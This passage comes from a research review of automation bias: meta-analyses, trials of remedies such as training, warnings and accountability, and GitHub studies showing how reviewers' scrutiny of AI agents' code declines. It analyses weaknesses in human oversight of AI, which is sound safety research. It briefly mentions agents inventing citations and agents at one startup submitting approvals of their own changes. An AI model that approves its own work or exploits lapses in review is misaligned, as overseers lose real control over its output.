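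This suggests that people pay more attention when reviewing a whole decision than when reviewing the many small actions that carry it out. The rejection rate doesn't prove this, though, because users often reject a plan when they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, neither of which requires finding a fault. To compare attention properly, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands and count how many people caught each.

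Reviewers would still need the later checks after approving a plan. The agent that sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names could have presented a sensible plan to "group related genes into families". A biologist would have approved it, and the mistake would have appeared only in the code.

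## Systematic reviews and pooled estimates

Anthropic's testers approved more than five in six dangerous commands, while the people checking emissions figures caught about four in five wrong digits. Because results differ this much, no single experiment is a good guide to the usual size of the effect. Several teams have therefore gathered the experiments into systematic reviews, and some have also run a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate.

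### Wrong advice and wrong decisions

Kate Goddard looked for experiments on over-reliance on decision support in any field, for a doctoral thesis and a 2012 article with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. The search ran from September 2009 to January 2010 and returned 13,821 papers from five databases. Goddard kept 74 studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation.

Only four of the studies were similar enough to pool. Each compared clinicians who received wrong output from a computer with clinicians who worked without it. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Goddard pooled the results and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

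These were hard cases, and many of the clinicians who agreed with the computer's mistake would have made it alone. After subtracting the 42% baseline from the 54%, the advice accounts for only about 12 percentage points.

Four studies are a weak basis for an average, and three of them are about reading electrocardiograms. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug infusions, which is closer to reviewing someone's work. They erred in 38 of 72 cases with computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 with handwritten ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The totals count decisions rather than people, and 30 physicians in one study made 360 of the 834 decisions, so the confidence interval may be too narrow. Goddard introduces the four as papers that found a fall in accuracy, so it is unclear whether a study that found no harm would have qualified. Some of the other 70 papers found no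 automation bias.

Another four studies recorded people's answers before and after they consulted the computer. In 6% to 11% of all cases, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias, because it leaves out anyone who was wrong from the start. The same people often gained more than they lost. In one of these studies, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. (None of the four had a group that simply thought again without the computer, so some of the switches might have happened anyway.)

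### When checking is laborious

The flight-simulator experiments suggested that people miss failures when they have other tasks to attend to. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested that view against 40 studies. They noted whether participants had one task or several, and rated how hard it was to verify what the automation had done. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a display, and when verification was complex.

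That fits the near-perfect detection by people who had only gauges to watch, since checking a gauge takes a glance. If Lyell and Coiera are right, freeing a reviewer from other tasks will help much less with checking a technical analysis than with monitoring a dashboard.

Lyell and Coiera's evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing different studies. Tasks that are hard to check are usually also hard to do, so people might have made more mistakes on them even without automation. They acknowledge that few of the studies tested their result statistically against a control condition.

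A direct test did not support the idea that laborious checking increases automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, varied task complexity within a single experiment on prescribing drugs. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. Perhaps even the complex prescriptions were fairly easy to check, at least compared with a research project. I still consider the link plausible but not established. The prediction that people will check less when checking takes longer doesn't specify how much longer it has to take before they change their behaviour.

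### The 70% threshold

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies to relate the benefit of an automated diagnostic aid to its reliability. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it. The margin of error for this threshold was plus or minus 14 percentage points.

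There is a simple reason to doubt that one threshold fits every task. Take the model applied earlier to the mammograms, in which a person adopts the aid's answer in a share *q* of cases and otherwise judges alone with accuracy *a*. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the person's accuracy with it is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*a*. This differs from *a* by

*q*(*r* − *a*),

so the aid helps whenever it is more accurate than the person, and harms whenever it is less accurate. On this model, a threshold of 70% would mostly reflect how well the participants in those 20 studies did unaided. A first-year student could gain from an agent that would only get in a specialist's way.

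"70% reliable" is also hard to define for a research agent, because reliability can be measured per claim or per paper. Suppose a paper contains 50 claims and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 61% of such papers would be free of error (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so the agent would be far above the 70% threshold measured per claim but below it measured per paper.

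People may still miss the failures of an aid that is above Wickens and Dixon's threshold, which concerns overall performance. Goddard's review includes several studies in which people became more complacent with highly reliable systems.

### People and AI together

If approval adds something, a reviewed output should be better than the AI's output alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this using 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

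| Performance of person and AI together | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
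| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows, which are the most useful for thinking about review, show that the combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

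Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The simple model would give the hotel result if people adopted the AI's answer in about 78% of cases, with no sense of when it was wrong. It cannot give the bird result, because 90% is higher than either score alone. People must have relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

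Approving or rejecting an agent's work is a choice between options, the type of task in which human-AI combinations did worse. As agents overtake their reviewers at more tasks, more reviews will also fall into the last row of the table. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which barely affect an average accuracy score. Groups therefore shouldn't drop human review everywhere the agent is better on average.

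The average of −0.23 is also a poor prediction for any particular task, because 97.7% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, which may have inflated the 0.64. The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased in the other direction, since the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

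### Explanations and feedback

Across Vaccaro's experiments, neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, came to a similar conclusion from 35 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Explanations often made people like a system more without making their decisions more accurate. Complex explanations added to the mental load in some studies, and very simple ones made people especially vulnerable to wrong advice in another. In an experiment on hiring, however, more thorough checking was associated with better decisions.

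Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. Still, two reviews with different methods both found that an explanation is not a dependable safeguard.

Feedback may make explanations more useful. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether each decision was right. When participants did get feedback, people and AI tended to do better together, and combining feedback with explanations looked particularly promising. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. This would make sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. But the experiments with feedback may also have used different tasks, so the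 comparison can't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

Researchers seldom get feedback of this kind. A programmer may learn within minutes that a change breaks the software, but a scientist who approves a subtly wrong analysis may never find out. Confidence is not a reliable substitute for that feedback. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident after using a conversational AI, even when they had just changed a right answer to a wrong one. One of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found that people carry trust over from one AI system to another, which they don't usually do with human colleagues. A reviewer might therefore trust a new agent because an old one did well.

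### What the studies count as automation bias

Three figures in Goddard's review could each be called "the rate of automation bias", depending on the definition. Clinicians made wrong decisions in 54% of cases with wrong advice, the advice raised the error rate by about 12 percentage points, and people abandoned a right answer in 6% to 11% of all cases. Romeo and Conti found a similar mix of measures, including agreement with wrong advice, complete changes of answer, and the weight people gave to the AI's view.

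Definitions of automation bias also vary. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Romeo and Conti instead treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable. An average over both forms doesn't show whether a research group's reviewers need to open the logs or to believe what they find there.

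Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias and pointed instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. In an experiment on employment decisions, participants selectively followed the algorithm's advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A researcher who hopes that removing duplicates improves a classifier may likewise quickly approve an agent's report that it does, but scrutinise a report that it doesn't. Experimenters could test for this by planting some errors that favour the reviewer's hypothesis and others that count against it.

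### Rare faults and missing answers

Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the experimenters simulated the AI and set its error rate. The pooled figures have the same problem. Goddard found that studies rarely stated how reliable the system was, so nobody can work out how the 26% would change with a more reliable one.

Experimenters use so many faults because rare ones take a long time to observe. If 1% of outputs are faulty, observing 20 faults takes about 2,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours of expert time at half an hour each. But the visual-search experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is stronger for rare conditions, under time pressure, and where the software makes acceptance the default. A short session full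 of faults may therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be after six months with a reliable agent.

The shortage of experts probably matters too, though its effect is harder to predict. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Both findings can be true, because experts who resist bad advice may also reject good advice, leaving their overall score unchanged.

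The largest gap is work that the reviewer could not have done alone. Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which participants could perform the task manually and verify the automation. Vaccaro and colleagues required a score for people working alone, which they acknowledge excluded tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help. A doctor can read an electrocardiogram without the computer, so Goddard could subtract the 42% of decisions that would have been wrong anyway. A reviewer of a long simulation study or an unfamiliar proof may have no unaided judgement to compare. For small analyses, a group could have a colleague do the same work by hand. For larger ones, planted errors are the closest substitute for known answers, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

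## Trials of training, warnings and accountability

A reviewer can catch more faults by checking better or by rejecting more of everything. To tell these apart, experimenters need to measure both the share of faults that reviewers catch and the share of sound outputs they reject. A remedy that raises both by the same amount has made reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

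*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and reports how often participants overrode wrong and right advice. With one display, participants overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. The first group caught more errors, but the gap between the two rates was about the same for both groups (11.6 and 12.8 percentage points), so neither group was clearly better at telling good advice from bad. Because most of the advice was right, the second group, which overrode less of it, handled more of it correctly (67% against 62%).

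### A second person, a prompt and a lesson

Skitka's follow-up experiment with 144 students tested three remedies at once. Forty-eight students flew the simulator alone, and the rest flew in pairs. For half of these crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the automated aid. Skitka told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's instructions and another third that they must. The remaining third were told that they must check and were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

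Only the lesson about errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Crews that received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must check and 3.84 for crews given the usual training, which told them that they could check. That is about a third fewer than with the usual training, but the crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

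No remedy reduced omission errors. As with the radiologists, a likely reason is that people have something specific to check when an instruction is wrong, but not when it is missing.

More surprisingly, adding a second person didn't help. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on this experiment, reports that teams were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events. If a student working alone misses two of six such events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 0.67 of them on average. Either the students in a pair watched less carefully because their partner was also watching, or both tended to miss the same events. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a co-author has other work.

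In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported a trial in which neither the training nor the prompt had an effect on professional aircrews. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so a short lesson may have added little.

Skitka does not report whether the trained students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions, so some of their improvement may have come from general suspicion of the aid. The students took the test right after the lesson, so the study does not show how long the effect would last.

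### Letting people see the aid fail

Skitka's students had all heard that the aid was fallible, but seeing an aid fail seems to work better than hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure that these students found out.

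In the test that followed, the aid announced nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned from the special training. These percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students.

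The training had no effect on how students handled wrong diagnoses. At the end of the session the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and about three quarters of the students in both groups acted on the diagnosis. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

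So the students became wary of a particular kind of failure rather than suspicious in general. They didn't waste effort on functions that had worked well, but they were unprepared for a new kind of failure. A researcher who has caught an agent inventing a citation may likewise check citations more carefully without looking any harder for a leaked test set.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether people who have seen the aid make one wrong diagnosis are less likely to act on the next. In the study, 88 students used the aid for either half an hour or two hours. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail acted on the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the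 readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others opened 92.0%, and they did not take measurably longer.

The remedy therefore added almost no work in this simulation, where a check takes a few clicks. It added a little more in Bahner's experiment, where the trained students looked at about a third more readings per minute while nothing was wrong. The extra checking in Reichenbach's experiment lasted for the full two hours, although the students' trust in the aid partly recovered. Neither experiment tested the students again on a later day.

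Reichenbach and colleagues also made the comparison that was missing from the experiments with doctors. They showed some students 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others 20. Six of 44 students made the error after 5 correct diagnoses, and 5 of 44 did after 20. Eleven errors are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they do not support the idea that carelessness builds up steadily with each correct answer.

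A trainer could tell people in advance what kinds of question an AI tends to get wrong. Earlier attempts at this with language models had little success. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) suggests that people may find some descriptions hard to apply to new questions. It proposes judging the teaching by whether people can predict the AI's errors, which would distinguish what they have learned from a general reluctance to accept its answers.

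### Warnings about AI error

A warning is easy to give, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

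| Experiment | What participants heard | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

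Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising the AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. Only the people who heard "20% wrong" and those who heard no figure differed significantly, and only in the second half of the AI's advice.

The second and third experiments used the same general warning. People who saw it made far fewer errors than those who did not in the second experiment, but almost as many in the third. Averaged over both experiments, the warning reduced errors by about 8 percentage points. This is small compared with the effect of the wrong AI advice, which in the third experiment raised the error rate about 30 points above that of people who received no advice.

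Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI was switched off. At that stage, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI's advice, while the warned group did not. But the direct comparison between the warned and unwarned groups, which is the test of the warning's effect, showed no significant difference. The evidence for lasting protection is therefore weak, and it covers only the last few minutes of a session of about a quarter of an hour.

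The warnings did not make people reject good advice, since error rates on the other samples were low and similar with or without a warning. However, people could see for themselves which colour was in the majority, and those without the AI classified 96% of the critical samples correctly. Someone who can't tell whether an agent's proof is right has no such independent answer, and could respond to a warning only by trusting all of the agent's work less.

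*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words a language model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

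### Making people answer for the result

Unlike a warning, accountability gives a reviewer a new reason to care about the outcome. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in an experiment published in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the cost model, since a person who expects to explain a mistake bears more of the loss from it.

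The same approach had no significant effect on professional pilots in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who made some of the pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But the experimenters found this only by looking back through the data, and a conscientious pilot will probably both check the instruments and report feeling responsible.

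Pilots are already accountable for every flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Researchers are similarly accountable for papers that carry their names, so requiring one more signature may not change how they review them. The bonus in the emissions experiment showed that paying people for accuracy is not a reliable substitute for accountability.

Accountability could lead reviewers to reject anything doubtful to be safe, if they are blamed for approving bad papers but not for rejecting good ones. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study described a similar legal pressure.

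### Pauses and second opinions

Some remedies are meant to direct extra checking to the cases that need it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which the software forced people to pause and consider the AI's advice whenever their trust in it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance overall and made their final decisions more accurate, so the pause did more than make people suspicious. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, shown when trust was low, did not stop people from rejecting good advice. The method depends on measuring trust well, and the military aviators' stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour.

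A pause gives people time to think but no new information. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing arguments for both sides would help. Its 192 participants answered difficult two-option questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but had no overall advantage. Because the model was right on three quarters of the questions, even a small loss on those could cancel a larger gain on the rest.

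In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants check the model's long answers by searching online. Participants were more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Some also received guidance from the model on how to research its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage. People may use these searches to find support for what they already believe.

Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial with 72 physicians tested a remedy for automation bias that displayed the AI system's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence signal for each case, which came from three other AI models. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations were wrong. The benchmark score is the same for every case, so on its own it can only make a physician more or less suspicious in general. The confidence signal could help a physician choose which cases to check, if it is low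 when the advice is wrong.

With this remedy, people must trust a second model to decide whether to trust the first. Language models learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes, in which case the signal would reassure the physician when a warning was most needed. Other models can also probably spot errors planted by an experimenter more easily than errors a model makes by itself, because the latter were plausible enough for at least one model to produce. Good results with planted errors would therefore probably overstate how well the remedy works in ordinary use.

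A reviewer of an agent's work must also find the error within a long record of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people verify such records. People using a display that listed the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had large consequences. A new display, which showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. They also reported more confidence in their judgements, which could undo some of the benefit of faster checking if it leads reviewers to stop looking sooner.

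## Records of how programmers review AI-written code

Programmers' review records cover months of ordinary work, whereas trials of remedies usually last an hour or two and the participants know they are being studied. On GitHub, a website where software projects share code and review changes to it, a reviewer can approve a pull request (a proposed change), ask for revisions or only comment, and can attach comments to particular lines. The site stores the time of each step but not how long anyone spent reading. Nobody planted errors in these projects, so the records show how often reviewers approved changes but not what share of errors they caught.

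### Silent approvals before AI agents

Programmers often approved each other's code without comment before AI agents started writing it. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% of the pull requests had reviews without comments. "LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", a common way to approve a change after a superficial look. When the researchers read reviews by hand, they judged those without comments superficial 3.5 times as often as the others.

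Pull requests with comment-free reviews also had more late commits, which are changes made to the code after the reviewer has approved it. However, programmers did not reopen the associated issues significantly more often. Reopened issues are a coarse measure of harm, since many faults never lead anyone to reopen an issue. Doğan cites an earlier study by McIntosh and colleagues of three open-source projects, in which changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release.

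Graphite, which sells code-review software, found in *PRs merged after minimal review* that 46% of merged pull requests had approvals without any comment. Another 19% had fewer than three words of review in total. In 8.4% of cases, several people approved and none commented, which could reflect diffusion of responsibility or simply agreement about a trivial fix.

An approval without comment is therefore a warning sign at most. The reviewer may have read a two-line change in full or approved a long one without reading it. If half or more of ordinary reviews contain no comments, a lack of comments on an agent's code does not by itself show an effect of AI.

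### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether individual reviewers treat AI agents' code differently as they review more of it. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by AI agents, and limited it to projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Of the 2,494 reviewers in this sample, 400 had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. These 400 wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

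Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's reviews chronologically into an early and a late half and compared the two, so that changes in who was reviewing would not be mistaken for changes in people's behaviour. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

They also divided each person's reviews into tenths and pooled the results. The table shows four of the tenths, and its last column covers reviews that neither approved the code nor requested changes.

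| Part of a reviewer's history | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| Fourth tenth | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% |
| Seventh tenth | 32.6% | 7.3% | 60.1% |
| Last tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

These are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, so the approval rate can rise even if reviewers accept the same pull requests. For example, a reviewer who approves after one comment-only review instead of two raises the rate from one in three to one in two. Excluding comment-only reviews, the approval rate rose from 71% in the first tenth to 88% in the last.

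Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of inline comments per review fell 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell by slightly more. Even so, more than half of the reviews in the last tenth were not approvals.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. The approval rate for these fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

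This comparison is weaker than the first because it tracks monthly averages rather than individual reviewers. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both the early and the late months for a paired comparison. It also doesn't explain why approvals of human-written code fell. Programmers may have given agents more of the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, which would raise approval rates for agents' code and lower them for human-written code even if every reviewer kept the same standard. The median agent-written pull request did not get smaller over the period, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because size is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

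### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that the agents deserved more trust. Their backlog may have grown, so that pull requests waited longer and then mostly got approved. Or out of habit they may have begun to approve by reflex.

They favour habituation over well-founded trust as the explanation. They reason that reviewers with well-founded trust would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a steady approval rate wrote about as many as before.

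This argument has two problems. Approvals usually need fewer comments than requests for changes, so reviewers who approve more will tend to comment less, whatever their reason for approving. And under the cost rule, a reviewer whose trust is well founded should inspect less, so a real fall in inspection would be consistent with either well-founded or misplaced trust.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents' work had improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. They tried to determine whether the reviewers or the agents had changed by fitting a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, which predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. The number of earlier reviews predicted approval and the date hardly did, which suggests that the reviewers had changed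 rather than the agents. But a reviewer's count of past reviews always rises over time, and few reviewers had done enough reviews to separate its effect from that of the date.

Experience could also improve the code itself. Many people who review an agent's pull request also gave it the task, and after twenty attempts they probably write clearer instructions and choose tasks that suit the agent. Their approval rate would then rise with experience, and only for agents, as it did here. If programmers had to repair a larger share of the late approvals than of the early ones after merging, that would be good evidence of habituation.

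The effect also differed between agents. Approval of GitHub Copilot's work rose by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and changed by close to zero for Codex and Cursor. The intervals for these three agents all include zero.

### Longer waits and the speed of the change

The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half, although reflexive approval should be quick. This time includes nights, meetings and other reviews, and a second review of a revised pull request also adds to it. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got a shorter reading. A longer queue is plausible, but nobody timed the reading, so the claim that it was shorter is a guess based on the number of comments.

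Dividing each reviewer's history into tenths also limits what the study can show about how quickly approval rose. A tenth is fewer than two reviews for the median reviewer, who wrote 17, but twenty for someone who wrote 200. The last tenth therefore combines one person's seventeenth review with another's two-hundredth, and the 52 people with 50 or more reviews count for more in the pooled figures. Approval stayed between 27% and 30% through the first four tenths and then rose unevenly, with no sudden jump, which is consistent with a gradual change over some tens of reviews and several weeks or months. Finding out how many approvals people give before they start to check less would require plotting the results against the number of reviews.

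A study that measures how reviewers change over time also can't detect those who never read carefully. If most of the loss of scrutiny comes at the start, as it seems to have done in the flight simulator and among Anthropic's testers, an increase from the first review to the last would capture only a small part of the problem.

### Merged without a visible review

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset with 174,567 human-written ones from the same projects and months. They used `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, to identify contributors who already had code in a project. Their abstract reports that about 80% of merged AI-co-authored changes from people without such code had no explicit review, but their detailed counts give 87% for that group and 79% for all merged AI-co-authored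 changes. For human-written changes, the figure was 20%.

A person submitted these "co-authored" changes under their own account. When an agent submitted the change under its own account, people had commented on or reviewed all but 2% of the merged pull requests. The difference probably comes from the counting rule, which ignores feedback from whoever submitted the pull request, since reviewers are unlikely to be so much stricter about one kind of agent-written code than another. A programmer who reads an agent's code closely and then submits it leaves no record of having read it. If the agent submits the same code, the programmer's comments count as feedback. The 79% therefore means that usually no second person gave feedback, though the programmer who submitted the code may have read it.

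With human-written code, newcomers to a project got more comments and waited longer than established contributors. With AI-co-authored code, newcomers got the fewest comments, and their changes were merged after about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers' human-written changes. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used the agents mainly for easy tasks. Some of the newcomers may also have been regular members of the project, since the method did not link one person's different usernames and ignored any code written after the project's first AI-co-authored change.

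Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. That figure includes many projects for which they had no human-written code to compare. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agent-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review, and people took part in 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. So most of the 61% seems to be due to the kind of project that uses agents rather than a more relaxed attitude to agents' code.

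About a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues had to count every silent approval as no review, which makes people look more careless than they are. They also counted a bare "LGTM" as human review, which overstates how careful people are.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a different collection of pull requests, from 2,860 projects. They separated pull requests that no human had reviewed from those in which the only human was the author (the person who had invoked the agent). They also built a theory of how agents affect review from blog posts and forum threads, which are the opinions in the title. The table compares the three studies.

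| Study | What was missing | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, merged changes | Feedback from any person except the submitter | 79% under a person's account, 2% under the agent's | 20% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | Any recorded review, by a person or a machine | 29% | 35% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | Any recorded review by a person | 70% | 69% |
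| Agarwal and colleagues, merged changes, average project | Any human review | 35% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged changes, average project | Any person other than the author | 75% | 52% |

The 79% figure can be used to argue that programmers have stopped reviewing agents' code, and the 70% and 69% figures to argue that they treat it like human code. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. In the average project Agarwal studied, someone other than the author looked at 48% of human-written changes. For agent-written changes, the share was 65% if the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer and 25% if that person counts as the author.

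The person who gave the agent the task knows better than anyone what the code should do, but also wants to finish and may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault. A researcher who checks their own agent's analysis is in the same position. A recorded approval does not guarantee that a person was involved, because at one startup the agents submitted the approvals themselves.

### More reviews with fewer comments

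Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For human-written pull requests, the share stayed at about 14%. Oversight of agent-written code appears to have become stronger, which they describe as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found.

The two results can both be true. Agarwal's figure measures whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu's measures what regular reviewers did when they reviewed one. If a project starts requiring review of every agent-written change, fewer changes will go unreviewed, but its reviewers will have more to read and may write less about each. The periods also hardly overlap. Yu's data end in July 2025, before most of the decline that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

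Better coverage also does not prove better checking. If a project begins to block every merge until a person has reviewed the change, its no-review rate drops to zero even if all of the reviews are rubber stamps. Merge times offer a little evidence that the reviews are more than a formality. As coverage rose, the median time to merge an agent-written change went from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. That allows more time for reading, though the changes may only have spent longer in a queue.

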